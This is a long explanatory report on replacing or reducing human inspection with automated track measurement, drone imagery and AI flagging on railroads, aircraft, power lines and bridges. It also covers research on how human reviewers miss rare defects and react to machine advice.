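|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific | March 29 | 2,198 | 10 |
| BNSF | April 5 in the south, July 5 in the north | 23,933 | 2 broad territories |
| CSX | July 1 | 4,516 | 1 |

BNSF already had an older waiver, which was due to expire on January 19, 2026. PolicyRisk's *BNSF Railway Pushes to Keep Laser Track Checks Rolling Longer* describes the railroad's request for six more months on the routes to Los Angeles and Seattle and in the coalfields of Wyoming. In February it was still working under an extension, according to BMWED (2026). Inspectors were therefore probably making fewer visits to some of BNSF's busiest track well before April, which makes the month before the new waiver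 a poor baseline for what full inspection finds there.

In its June letter to Congress, BMWED said that in the first monthly reports, BNSF had listed more than 1,000 untested miles and Union Pacific more than 100, which is about 5% of Union Pacific's covered track. Missing a few miles is normal when equipment breaks down, but no automated test then replaces the human inspection the railroad wants to skip on those miles.

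The union also reported that Union Pacific's Routes 2, 4 and 6 exceeded the limit for severe defects in the first month. Under the waiver, inspectors should then have gone back to checking those routes twice a week. If each route is a reporting group of a couple of hundred miles, a single severe defect could have been enough to exceed the limit, so the result may reflect the size of the groups more than the condition of the track. It does show that the limit can be exceeded in practice. BNSF is much less likely to exceed it because it has only two, very large groups.

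BMWED counted three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver track in just over a month. In September, Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reported no track-caused derailments there since the waiver began. Both could be correct, because a broken wheel or a crew's mistake can also derail a train. The waiver requires a cause analysis only for derailments caused by the track, so readers have to trust the railroad's first judgment about the cause. According to the union, BNSF's first report contained no derailment data, although the waiver requires a list.

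Union Pacific's clean record may be weak evidence on the safety of fewer inspections, because the company may not have cut them. FRA has said that data from a railroad that makes no reduction cannot help show that reductions are safe. Union Pacific says it inspects more often than the waiver requires and that its coverage rose from 17,000 track miles in March to 29,000 in June. If all of that was visual inspection of the 2,198 waiver miles, it comes to about three passes a week, more than the old rule required. The total may include machine runs or other track, which would fit the union's report of a cut to one visual inspection a week. The monthly reports should settle this, since each railroad has to report how far it has reduced its visual inspections.

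Union Pacific also makes a fair point about severity. It says routine maintenance could safely address 96% of the defects that inspectors found on waiver routes. The other 4% matter most here, and it would be useful to know how much longer each would have gone unnoticed if inspectors had visited less often.

In CSX's baseline data, inspectors who went to verify defects reported by its machines found no defect in a third of cases. These may have been false alarms, but rails that spread under a heavy car can spring back before an inspector measures them. A railroad that dismissed every unconfirmed report as a machine error could therefore miss real defects. Someone should at least measure those spots again under load.

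Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. BMWED complains that Union Pacific and BNSF submitted lists of defects without the underlying measurements, and that CSX marked its track charts as proprietary. A technical problem kept BNSF's charts off the public docket until after its inspections had dropped.

### The derailments near Altoona

Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on August 2, 2026. Nine days later, about a dozen cars derailed at Horseshoe Curve, just west of the city, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Off the rails* (2026). More cars derailed nearby on October 23. Given the timing, people might suspect that the waiver contributed to the derailments.

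The timing is misleading. Trains had also derailed near the city in February and March, before the waiver applied. Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror in late October that it had not reduced its visual inspections in the region. If that is true, none of these four derailments happened under a reduced schedule.

On December 1, five more cars derailed in downtown Altoona, including a tank car carrying a hazardous material, but nothing leaked. Kibler (2026), in *Norfolk Southern cars derail again in Altoona*, counts this as the fifth derailment of the year on the railroad's tracks in Blair County and the 20th since 2014. The other 15 happened over the previous 12 years, a little more than one a year, so 2026 was unusually bad.

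Something may well be wrong with this stretch of railroad or the way trains run on it. After the fourth derailment, the local congressman, John Joyce, asked Norfolk Southern why its routine inspections had not identified the risk. His office said the first four derailments involved at least 100 cars in total (Kibler, 2026, *Joyce wants answers on string of railroad mishaps*). If the cause is a track defect, inspectors missed it while working at the full rate with machines to help them. Track inspections would not have prevented the derailments if the cause is instead how the railroad makes up or handles its trains on a steep, curving line.

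Norfolk Southern's choice also allows a useful comparison. It now has track with automated measurement and full visual inspection, while other railroads have track with automated measurement and reduced visual inspection.

### What each side wants, and the Secure Tracks Act

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) describes the five-year waiver as a way to expand field testing and collect data. The railroads had claimed that the waiver would let them find defects earlier, reduce injuries to inspectors and operate more efficiently, and FRA replied that it needs data to confirm each claim. But FRA made collecting that data optional. CSX declined to collect it, and BMWED says the first reports from the other two railroads contained no approved measure of injuries.

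The railroads want to cut patrols further than FRA has allowed, and argue that inspectors are more useful at switches and trouble spots than on routine patrols. According to MxV Rail's figures, one clear gain from cutting visits to one a week was that inspectors spent about a quarter less time on the track, which means less exposure to trains and fewer interruptions to traffic.

The union wants railroads to run the machines more often and keep all the human inspections. Cardwell (2025), in *BMWED-IBT President Tony Cardwell Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision*, called the railroads' request "the most aggressive railroad safety rollback proposal in decades". The union's members would lose work if railroads did fewer human inspections, but the union is right that a railroad can get the benefit of the lasers without the waiver.

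A bill before Congress would largely give the union what it wants. Senators Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *Secure Tracks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in March 2026, and the House has a companion bill. The bill would require two visual inspections a week on main lines with speeds at or above the middle of the range for ordinary track, which would in practice end the waiver on those lines. In their summary, Baldwin and Hawley stress that the lasers miss problems such as worn switch parts, vandalism and trespassers.

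The bill would also stop the government from granting a waiver if the alternative method "fails to identify or detect all defect conditions" that FRA recognizes as unsafe. The lasers could not meet that standard, and neither could visual inspection, because nobody can see a crack inside a rail. Comparing the whole inspection program, including both people and machines, before and after a change would make more sense than requiring a single method to find every defect.

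The bill would require at least four laser measurement runs a year on the busiest freight lines, compared with at least 12 under the waiver. Railroads could run more, and many do, but a railroad that did only the minimum would have twice as many human inspections as under the waiver and a third as many automated ones.

Representative Dina Titus offered the same ban on waivers as an amendment in the House Transportation Committee. In May the union, BMWED, announced a "Legislative Victory" in its *Latest News & Stories*. The waiver was still in force in the fall.

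### A comparison that would isolate the effect

FRA mainly plans to compare each railroad's track before and after its waiver starts. That has the same flaw as the pilot figures, because a railroad may start measuring more often just as it starts inspecting less. The appeals court that ruled for BNSF described a better comparison, in which track with automated measurement and full visual inspection is compared to track with the same measurement but fewer visual inspections.

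To make that comparison fair, FRA could ask a railroad to pair subdivisions with similar traffic, speeds, weather and numbers of switches. The railroad would measure the track in both subdivisions equally often and follow the same repair deadlines. After several months, once it had dealt with the backlog of defects found by the extra measurement, a coin toss would decide which subdivision in each pair dropped to one visual inspection a week. The coin toss matters because a railroad left to choose would sensibly cut inspections where its track was best. The same problem affects comparisons with Norfolk Southern's line at Altoona, where the railroad may have kept its inspectors because of the derailments.

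Counting derailments would take too long. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase, the trial would need about 430 track-caused derailments on the fully inspected lines and 520 on the others, but the whole country had 382 in 2020. The number of defects inspectors report would not be a suitable measure either, because inspectors who visit half as often have fewer chances to report defects.

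A better measure is the number of dangerous defects on the track that nobody has yet reported. FRA's inspectors could walk randomly chosen miles in both sets of subdivisions, without warning, and count these defects. For defects that only people can find, halving the visits should roughly double the time each one goes unnoticed, and so double the number on the track at any time. A difference that large would show up after the inspectors had found about 25 such defects in one set of subdivisions and 50 in the other. They should also record the type of each defect, because twice as many slowly rotting ties might be acceptable for a few extra days, but twice as many broken joint bars would be a reason to bring back the second inspection.

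BNSF's staggered start offered a rough version of this trial. From April to July 2026, its southern lines were on the reduced schedule while its northern lines had not yet joined the national waiver. Some northern track may already have been inspected less often under the older waiver, and FRA would have had to exclude it. But unannounced checks on the rest could have provided the first direct evidence of what the second weekly inspection was finding.

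## Replacing close inspection of aircraft and bridges with images

The track waiver lets inspectors go out less often, but they still see the track itself on each visit. At some airlines, technicians check aircraft as often as before but can examine drone photographs instead of going up to the surface. Bridge owners also use drones, although US rules still require someone to get within arm's length of the most important steel members.

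Most public information about drone inspections of aircraft comes from companies that use or sell the drones. Better evidence about what image review misses comes from California's power lines, where an independent monitor has examined thousands of poles from the ground.

### A drone check after a lightning strike

Lightning usually hits an aircraft at an extremity, such as the nose or a wingtip. As the aircraft keeps moving, the strike can leave a trail of small burns and damaged rivets along the skin. Someone then has to examine the whole exterior, much of it high above the hangar floor. This takes up to 16 hours of labor on an Airbus A350, according to FlightGlobal.

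In Delta's version of the check, the drone flies itself around the aircraft while technicians read its photographs. Anyone who finds a mark in a photograph has to say exactly where it is. The system used by Jet Aviation, a Swiss-based business-jet service company, gives the position relative to the frames (the ribs under the skin) and stringers (the lengthwise stiffeners). A Delta spokesperson says in Halldale's *Adding the sUAS to the Maintainers Toolkit* that manual inspection remains available at any time, so someone can go up and look if a photograph leaves room for doubt. Technicians and inspectors then decide whether the aircraft is fit to fly, and an authorized person signs the record.

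The drone saves less time than it first appears to. The 16 hours is the total for everyone working on the check, so four technicians might finish in about four hours. Delta's *Industry first* says the drone lets staff reach a decision up to 82% faster. If that refers to the same 16 hours, the check would still take about three hours of labor. The larger benefit may come after a storm, when several aircraft need checking at once and there aren't enough people or lifts.

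This check is a general visual inspection, which looks for obvious damage. Under MSG-3, the airline industry's standard method for planning maintenance, an inspector normally does it from within touching distance. A detailed inspection is more intensive and may require a mirror, a magnifying lens or a clean surface. Approval to use photographs for general visual inspections does not show that they are good enough for detailed ones.

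### Two routes to approval

An airline can add the drone to its own maintenance manual and persuade its regulator that the result is equivalent to a normal inspection. One document can then cover every aircraft type the airline flies, but no other airline can use it. Alternatively, the aircraft manufacturer can test the drone and list it in the aircraft's manual as another way to do a particular task. This takes longer because manufacturers usually approve one task or aircraft type at a time, but every operator of that type can then use the drone for that task.

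Delta took the first route. It began exploring drones in 2017 and stepped up testing in 2021, according to Aviation Week's *Delta Obtains FAA Acceptance For Drone Inspections On Mainline Fleet*. The FAA accepted the plan in February 2024, and Delta added drone checks for lightning damage to its manuals that June. The airline then had 916 aircraft, including 240 Boeing 717s, 757s and 767s that Boeing's later decision to include drones in the 737 manual would not have covered.

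The table compares the approvals.

| | Delta | Jet Aviation | Airbus and Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepted it | FAA, for this airline | Swiss civil aviation office, for this company | The manufacturer, for any operator |
| What it covers | Checks after lightning strikes, across the main fleet | General visual inspections and lightning checks | Specific tasks on specific aircraft types |
| Who makes the finding | A person, who reads every photograph | Software analyzes the photographs and an inspector validates the result | A person |
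| Evidence required | Comparison with the usual inspection | Equivalence to the usual inspection | The manufacturer's own tests |

Delta compared the two methods across different shifts, technicians and aircraft types, which was sensible because a method that works for an enthusiastic technician on a quiet afternoon may not work for a tired one at night. It also invited the FAA to watch and adjusted the system when technicians found problems. But Delta's public accounts of the trial omit how many strike marks each method found, so another airline can't use them to judge how well the drone performs.

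Showing that two methods are equivalent takes more defects than people might expect. Suppose technicians find 90% of strike marks with each method, and misses with one are unrelated to misses with the other. The airline would need about 110 marks that technicians had looked for with both methods to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the drone method is no more than 10 percentage points worse. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 450 marks. A trial with 20 marks could easily find no difference even if one method were much worse.

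A common standard may make these trials easier to compare. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has drafted guidance on equivalence and on training people to inspect from images. Its *Open Consultation for ED-359* (2026) took comments until October 20. The first version of the guidance leaves out machine learning because the organizations involved did not consider it a priority.

### How much the AI decides

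An inspector still has to validate the software's analysis at Jet Aviation, whose approval sounds like the most advanced use of AI, according to the company's page *AI Drone Inspections for Aircraft Maintenance*. AviationPros' *Jet Aviation Gets Swiss Approval To Use Automated Drone and AI* (2024) describes the approval as covering "automated drone and AI technology". Customers of Mainblades, Delta's drone supplier, also still review the photographs, though some use AI to do it faster. Mainblades told Aviation Week that it hopes to cut the time per photograph from 20–30 seconds to under 10. At that speed, reviewers may do little more than agree with the software.

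Jet Aviation also says its system can detect defects as small as one square millimeter and a tenth of a millimeter deep. A buyer would still need to know how often it detects defects of that size, on painted and dirty aircraft as well as clean ones.

Singapore's regulator has said that before it allows AI in inspections, a company would have to work with a manufacturer and an airline to show that the results were similar to or better than an engineer's. Nobody had applied when Aviation Week asked in 2025. Boeing has developed its own damage-detection software, and *Autonomous Inspection* (Ransick, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) describes its use with drones on C-17 military transports in Hawaii.

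Mechanics could never look closely inside an engine without taking it apart, so images didn't replace close inspection there. They feed a borescope, a small camera on a thin tube, through a port in the casing and turn the engine so that each blade passes in front of it. AI can help by counting the blades, picking out the clearest frames and marking possible nicks or cracks. The mechanic can also turn the engine back and look again, which someone reviewing a finished set of drone photographs cannot do. That advantage is lost if the software analyzes a recording afterward. The trial should therefore use recordings from ordinary shifts, including blurred ones, and compare the results with what mechanics find when they remove the blades. A mechanic's verdict on an image isn't a reliable standard for comparison, because people can dismiss real signs of cracks, as they did with images of fan blades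 in the United failures.

### What drone photographs missed on power lines

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, has gone much further than any airline. In the areas with the highest fire risk, it inspected its local power lines mostly from the ground in 2023 and mostly by drone from 2024. The drone takes seven to 30 photographs of a pole, and a qualified electrical worker examines them at a desk. In 2025, PG&E completed about 267,000 drone inspections in these areas and about 10,000 from the ground.

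The state regulator requires PG&E to have an independent safety monitor, the consulting firm Filsinger Energy Partners. The firm's inspectors examine poles from the ground and compare what they see with PG&E's photographs and records. Because the inspectors see the tops of the poles only from a distance, this check compares two viewpoints that each have blind spots.

The Independent Safety Monitor's *ISM Status Update Report 5* (2024) comes closest to giving a miss rate. About 525 poles had enough damage to need a repair order, and PG&E had issued one for 483, leaving 42 poles (8%) without one. The monitor compared photographs of the 525 poles and found several with structural damage that the drone images had not shown, including rotten poles with daylight visible through them.

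The true miss rate for drone images could be higher or lower than 8%. Some of the 483 repair orders may have come from earlier ground inspections, which would make the drones look better than they were. The monitor may have missed damage at the tops of poles. On the other hand, PG&E's staff may have seen damage on some of the 42 and judged it acceptable.

PG&E's own numbers look far better. Reviewers rechecked 36,750 inspections done in 2023 on its high-voltage transmission lines and found 301 critical misses, a rate of 0.8%. By July 2025, PG&E was reporting that 99.99% of rechecked inspections on its local lines had passed, against a target of 95%, according to the Independent Safety Monitor's *ISM Status Update Report 7* (2025).

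These pass rates have the same flaw as accuracy scores for software, because most poles have no urgent defect to miss. In 2025, PG&E's drone inspections in the high-risk areas led to repair orders in the three most urgent categories at no more than about 2.3% of poles. An inspector who never reported an urgent defect would therefore pass about 98% of the time, which is above the target. The detection rate for urgent defects would be a better measure.

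Reviewers, who each recheck about 40 inspections a day at a desk, also can't see what the camera failed to capture. A smaller PG&E team checks about 2,000 inspections a year in the field, mostly from the ground. By July 2025, it had found only two discrepancies on local lines, one of them a broken or damaged pole. However, the monitor had found pole damage that PG&E hadn't identified at 1.2% of the roughly 10,000 poles it inspected in 2024. At that rate, PG&E's team would have found about 10 damaged poles by July. Perhaps PG&E's inspections had improved, or its team and the monitor disagreed about how much damage matters.

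The types of defect are more informative than the totals. The Independent Safety Monitor's *ISM Status Update Report 6* (2025) describes drones missing trees that rubbed against the wires running to houses, and crossarm damage visible only from below. Viewing from above, drones were much better at finding leaking transformers and damage on the tops of crossarms. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) adds exposed ground wires less than eight feet up, which would be hard for an inspector on foot to miss. In 2024, PG&E discussed adding more angles to its list of required photographs, and it was still discussing this in 2026.

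The list of required photographs can matter as much as the camera. PG&E's regular drone inspections had concentrated on transmission towers. In 2025, the company tried photographing the wires between towers at close range, about every 50 feet along 1,550 spans. Reviewers found 2,044 splices, where two lengths of wire join, compared with 774 from the regular inspections of the same spans. They also issued 85 new repair orders. Seven were in the most urgent class, and six of those were for defects in the middle of a span.

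PG&E planned a much better test for 2026, in which separate teams would inspect the same 20,000 poles from the ground and by drone without seeing each other's results. A third party would compare the findings, and PG&E would then decide whether drone inspections could count toward the detailed inspections that state rules require. It has kept sending people to each pole every five years for those inspections. At the rates found in 2025, roughly 250 defects on the 20,000 poles would need repair within months and only about 45 would need it immediately, so the test should give a fairly precise result for the first group and a rough one for the second.

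Defect counts don't show whether the missed defects mattered. Thurston, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Analytics for Asset Management*, describe work by PG&E and the engineering firm Exponent that also tracks how long equipment survives after each kind of inspection. If poles that passed a drone inspection fail sooner than similar poles that passed a ground inspection, the drone inspections are probably missing important defects.

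### Bridge members that need a hands-on inspection

The National Bridge Inspection Standards, the federal rules for highway bridges, now call fracture-critical members like the girder at Memphis "nonredundant steel tension members." They are in tension, meaning the load pulls on them and tends to open any crack, and no other part of the bridge can reliably take over if one breaks.

The rules require a hands-on inspection of these members, with the inspector within arm's length. The normal maximum interval is 24 months, or 12 if the member is in poor condition. The team leader must also have special training in inspecting them. A photograph from a drone 10 feet away doesn't meet the definition, however sharp it is. But the owner can use a drone to plan the climb, document what inspectors find, and take extra photographs between visits. Inspectors can rely more on images for parts of the bridge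 that don't need a hands-on inspection.

The rule arguably gives too much credit to being close. For years, inspectors at Memphis missed a crack that was visible in drone video. In the test by Kompanets and colleagues, a neural network with sharp enough photographs found short cracks better than the Purdue inspectors did from a lift. If that result held up in the field, a drone with good software would find more cracks than a person on a rope.

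The test result probably doesn't apply to every kind of crack, since the test included only cracks that inspectors had already found. The field trials on concrete piers and decks don't settle the question either, because cracks in concrete look different from cracks in a steel tension member and are usually less serious. A useful trial would have to inspect the same steel members with both a hands-on team and a drone, then clean the steel and test the welds with ultrasound to find what each had missed. Until someone runs that trial, it makes more sense to add drones to hands-on inspection than to replace it.

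Bridge owners can also reduce climbs if the state shows, by an approved engineering method, that a member has enough redundancy. A member can qualify because the rest of the structure could carry the load or because it consists of separate pieces that wouldn't all crack together. The special hands-on requirement then no longer applies. Redundancy is a better reason to reduce close inspection than good photographs, because the bridge should survive a crack that everyone has missed.

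### What inspectors lose and gain by working from images

An inspector at the surface can push on a fitting to see whether it moves, as someone had to do with the screws at Audenshaw. They can also tap concrete or a bonded aircraft panel and listen for the dull sound that suggests its layers have separated. Other sensors can provide some of the information that images miss. Donecle is testing a system that warms composite panels and uses a thermal camera to look for separated layers or trapped water. The head of Mainblades is wary of such sensors, partly because they might find something inside a panel that grounds the aircraft, even though a general visual inspection doesn't cover the inside. An airline should decide how it would respond to such a finding before it starts using these sensors.

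An inspector on site can also move their head or a flashlight until a crack catches the light, while a photograph fixes both the angle and the lighting. In 2024, the Independent Safety Monitor checked 40 poles whose repair orders PG&E had flagged for cancellation after reviewing drone images. Two had splits that the photographs may not have shown because of the angle. PG&E replied that a bolt already held one of the splits together and that the pole had passed a strength test. PG&E may well be right, but no one could have confirmed that from the photographs alone.

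An inspector reviewing images at a desk can't wipe dirt off a weld, as an inspector on a lift could, and has to ask someone else to do it.

The most serious loss may be the chance to check a suspicion immediately. An inspector who notices rust bleeding from a joint can look behind it straight away. A person reading images has to send someone back, and may be tempted to dismiss the mark as a stain. Sending someone back is easy at Delta, where the aircraft is still at the maintenance base while technicians read the photographs. On a bridge, a second look may mean another lane closure weeks later. Reading the images before the crew leaves would make it much easier to act on doubts.

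One benefit of images is easier access. A drone can reach the top of an airliner's tail in minutes, with no risk of anyone falling. It can also take the same photographs each time. Comparing them makes slow changes easier to spot, but nobody made such a comparison for the United fan blades.

People can also search stored images for things nobody thought to check during the inspection. PG&E learned that certain wire connectors were causing fires, but its records didn't show where they were, so it built an AI system called Waldo to look for them in its old drone photographs. According to Filsinger Energy Partners, Waldo has examined images of about 300,000 poles and identified about 160,000 locations with high-risk connectors. In tests on the three riskiest types, 79% to 94% of its identifications were correct. Those figures don't measure how many connectors it missed, so a pole where Waldo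 found none could have some. Still, sending people to look at 300,000 poles would have taken far longer.

Outsiders can use the record too. The monitor reviewed 33 urgent or fairly urgent repair orders that PG&E had canceled. For one, PG&E had recorded the work as complete, but the monitor could find no photograph of a new pole. A crew went to look and found the damaged pole still there. If PG&E had required a photograph before closing the order, it could have caught the mistake itself.

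### One aircraft check and one bridge member

An airline considering drones for lightning checks first has to decide whether to rely on the manufacturer's manual or seek its own approval. An airline with only 737s can probably rely on the manual and skip its own trial. One with a mixed fleet may need its own approval, and should compare drone images with close inspection on both metal and composite aircraft, since lightning can damage the layers beneath a composite surface without leaving much of a mark.

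The airline then has to decide when a photograph isn't enough. It could require a technician to go up whenever the drone misses part of the surface, an image is blurred, or two readers disagree about a mark. It should keep the lifts and enough trained people to do this at every base where it uses the drone. Letting AI discard photographs at the start would be unwise, because the airline's trial will have shown only that people reading all of them can match a normal inspection. Removing half the photographs would be a new method that needs its own trial.

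The owner of a bridge with a nonredundant tension girder has to keep the hands-on inspection unless an engineer can show that the girder is redundant, but can still choose when to fly the drone. Flying it before the climb would let the team go straight to suspicious welds, though they would still have to examine the rest of the girder. Flying it halfway between two hands-on inspections would give inspectors another chance to find a crack that they missed or that was too small to see last time. For a flight between inspections, the owner should specify the welds to photograph, the distance and the resolution, and name the person who will read the images. If the images show a possible crack, the owner should send someone to the girder at once instead of waiting for the next hands-on inspection.

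## Designing human review of what the machine reports

A person reviewing images from a drone or an inspection train may search each one carefully or just click through them, and the records can look the same either way. Review can become a formality even when nobody is lazy, because when defects are rare, almost every flag is a false alarm, and a reviewer who gets used to dismissing flags is almost always right.

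Managers can influence how well people review the machine's reports by choosing how many images it flags, what the reviewer sees on the screen, and who acts on a confirmed defect. Psychologists have tested some of these choices, mostly on people looking for cancers in mammograms or weapons in baggage. Few of the experiments involved inspectors, so an organization should check whether the results hold for its own reviewers.

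### One real defect in 212 flags

Suppose a railroad's cameras take 1,000,000 images in a season and 100 of them show a defect. The machine detects 95% of the defects and wrongly flags 2% of the images without defects. It therefore flags 95 real defects and 19,998 images without defects, so about one flag in 212 is real. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 99.5% of the time.

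One person would need about 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work, to read the flagged images at 25 seconds each, the middle of the range Mainblades quotes for aircraft photographs. Each day, they would review more than 1,100 flags, of which five or six would be real defects.

Setting the threshold to flag more images reduces the machine's misses but takes more of the reviewer's time. The table's 2% row is the example above. The other rows assume that the machine's scores for sound and defective images form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, so a real system's figures will differ.

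| False alarm rate | Images flagged | Defects flagged | Defects the machine misses | Flags per real defect | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,093 | 98 | 2 | 511 | 348 hours |
| 2% | 20,093 | 95 | 5 | 212 | 140 hours |
| 0.5% | 5,086 | 87 | 13 | 58 | 35 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,073 | 73 | 27 | 15 | 7 hours |

Lowering the threshold from the 2% row to the 5% row flags three more defects and adds about 208 hours of reading. A bridge owner might accept the extra hours to catch a cracked girder. But flagging a defect helps only if the reviewer recognizes it, and people are worse at recognizing things they seldom see.

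### Why people miss what they rarely see

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When half of the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. When only one image in 100 contained a target, they missed 30%.

Wolfe later helped test whether this also happens to experts doing their normal jobs. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancers and 50 without into the routine work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so that only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting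 of about three hours and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six.

The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment, but they would presumably try at least as hard when they thought a real patient was involved. Evans and colleagues name examining bridges for fatigue cracks as a similar task.

If the machine flags 95 of 100 real defects and the reviewer misses 30% of those 95, together they find about 67. If the reviewer misses only 12%, they find about 84. At the 30% rate, the reviewer misses 28 or 29 defects and the machine misses five, so improving the review could matter much more than buying better software.

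Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much readier to answer that nothing was there when targets became rare. They found no reliable change in people's ability to tell a target from the background. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. The estimated effect may be somewhat exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

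Eye-tracking studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses in its 60-participant experiment to lapses of attention.

A manager should account for the reviewer's misses when setting the threshold. A reviewer who recognizes 70% of flagged defects finds about 67 in the 2% row of the table and about 69 in the 5% row. But if the 30,000 extra false alarms in the 5% row pushed the reviewer's detection rate below about 68%, they would find fewer defects than in the 2% row. In the 0.5% row, they would find more than in the 2% row if their detection rate rose above about 76%.

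The published research doesn't show whether either would happen. Caruso and colleagues found that larger differences in prevalence went with larger shifts, but few of the studies used a prevalence below 1%. An organization could find out by running seeded defects through the review at two thresholds. It would also have to check which types of defect the stricter threshold misses.

### Vigilance and the length of a session

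The vigilance research Bainbridge relied on concerns a slightly different problem. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948), people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

Those signals disappeared whether or not anyone had seen them, but a photograph stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* emphasizes this difference. Someone reading photographs can take a break without missing anything, so the half-hour limit may not apply directly. But people miss rare targets even when they can look for as long as they like.

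European Union airport rules normally limit X-ray screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing. That is a sensible precaution for screening a stream of bags, but it hasn't been tested for work at a review desk and shouldn't simply be copied there. The organization could instead plot how many seeded defects its reviewers miss against how long they have been working. If misses rise after 40 minutes, for example, it has a good reason to limit sessions to that length.

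### Following the machine and ignoring it

Reviewers can show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to point out. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on this bias and on complacency, in which people check an automated system too little because it usually works. Complacency appeared mostly when other tasks competed for people's attention. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

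That makes telling reviewers to check carefully a weak safeguard. It is also a reason not to give the review to a track supervisor who answers the phone all day.

A more recent experiment shows errors in both directions. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used mammograms from 220 women, many of whom had cancer. An AI or one of five radiologists read each case and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then read all the cases with the boxes visible, and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. This produced 1,760 pairs of readings.

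In 52 pairs, the first reader missed a cancer, and in 32 of those the second reader missed it too. The lack of a box may have reassured the second readers, but the study can't show how much, because these cancers were probably harder than average to detect and nobody read them without seeing the boxes. The second readers also let stand 201 of the first readers' 394 false alarms.

They also sometimes rejected good advice. In 13 pairs, they dismissed a correct finding, apparently always from the AI, which had raised more false alarms than the average radiologist. As first readers, the AI and the radiologists had found similar shares of the cancers, but the final readings found 85.2% of the cancers when the AI went first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. The 13 dismissals are enough to explain that gap of about ten cancers.

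A reviewer facing 211 false alarms for every real defect could easily develop the same distrust. Part of the remedy is to make the machine raise fewer false alarms, which would give people less reason to ignore it.

It also seems better to tell reviewers which marks come from a machine. When Sossavi and colleagues revealed whether the first reader was the AI or a person, the second readers' correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1%.

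### Comparing the design choices

France-Peterson, Multer and Melnik (2023) write in *Human-Automation Teaming in Track Inspection* that many developers automate as much as the technology allows and rely on people to handle its limitations. They recommend instead working out the roles of people and machines together, before settling the detailed design. For a review desk, that means deciding how the reviewer will work before the vendor fixes what appears on the screen.

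The table compares six choices, with the extra time each would take for the 20,093 flags in the example.

| Design choice | Evidence | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Person judges before seeing the machine's mark | Indirect | About 28 hours, at 5 seconds an image |
| Two independent readers | Standard in much breast screening, but mixed results for rare targets | 140 hours |
| Test images with known defects | Good in the laboratory, for defects like those in the test images | 2 to 46 hours, depending on how many |
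| Feedback on misses | Promising together with frequent test images | Very little |
| Limits on session length | Old experiments on vigilance, little on photographs | None, but it may take more reviewers |
| Mandatory reasons for dismissing a flag | Accident records more than experiments | About 28 hours, at 5 seconds a flag |

**Judging before seeing the mark.** People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). But one person would need about 6,900 hours to review all million images without the machine's marks, which would defeat the purpose of using the machine. A faster alternative is to show the reviewer only the flagged images without the machine's box, ask them to mark any defects, and then reveal the box.

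The reviewer would still know that the machine had flagged every image. Mixing in 2,000 unflagged images would make the reviewer less sure that any given image had been flagged, and would add about 14 hours of review. Those images would also form part of the audit of unflagged items.

If two people check the same results separately, each misses 30% of the defects, and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of the defects will get past both. Real misses overlap, as they did in the Purdue trial. Research on whether a second searcher helps with rare targets is also mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a second searcher reduced the effect and another in which it didn't.

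In one of Wolfe's later experiments, having two people work together on the same search did not help. A review desk should have its readers work separately and send disagreements to a third person or to the site. If the second reader can see that the first has dismissed a flag, the second reading may add little, even though the organization pays for it.

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which inserts a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system reveals that it was a test. In the US, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take extra training. Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor staff, but seeing targets more often might also help screeners notice real ones.

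Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing misses, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't work. The only method that worked was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues then tested whether scattering the known targets through the work would do as well. They had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a real target in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 test displays with feedback raised detection of the real targets, whether the test displays were scattered or in one block. False alarms stayed around 2% or lower.

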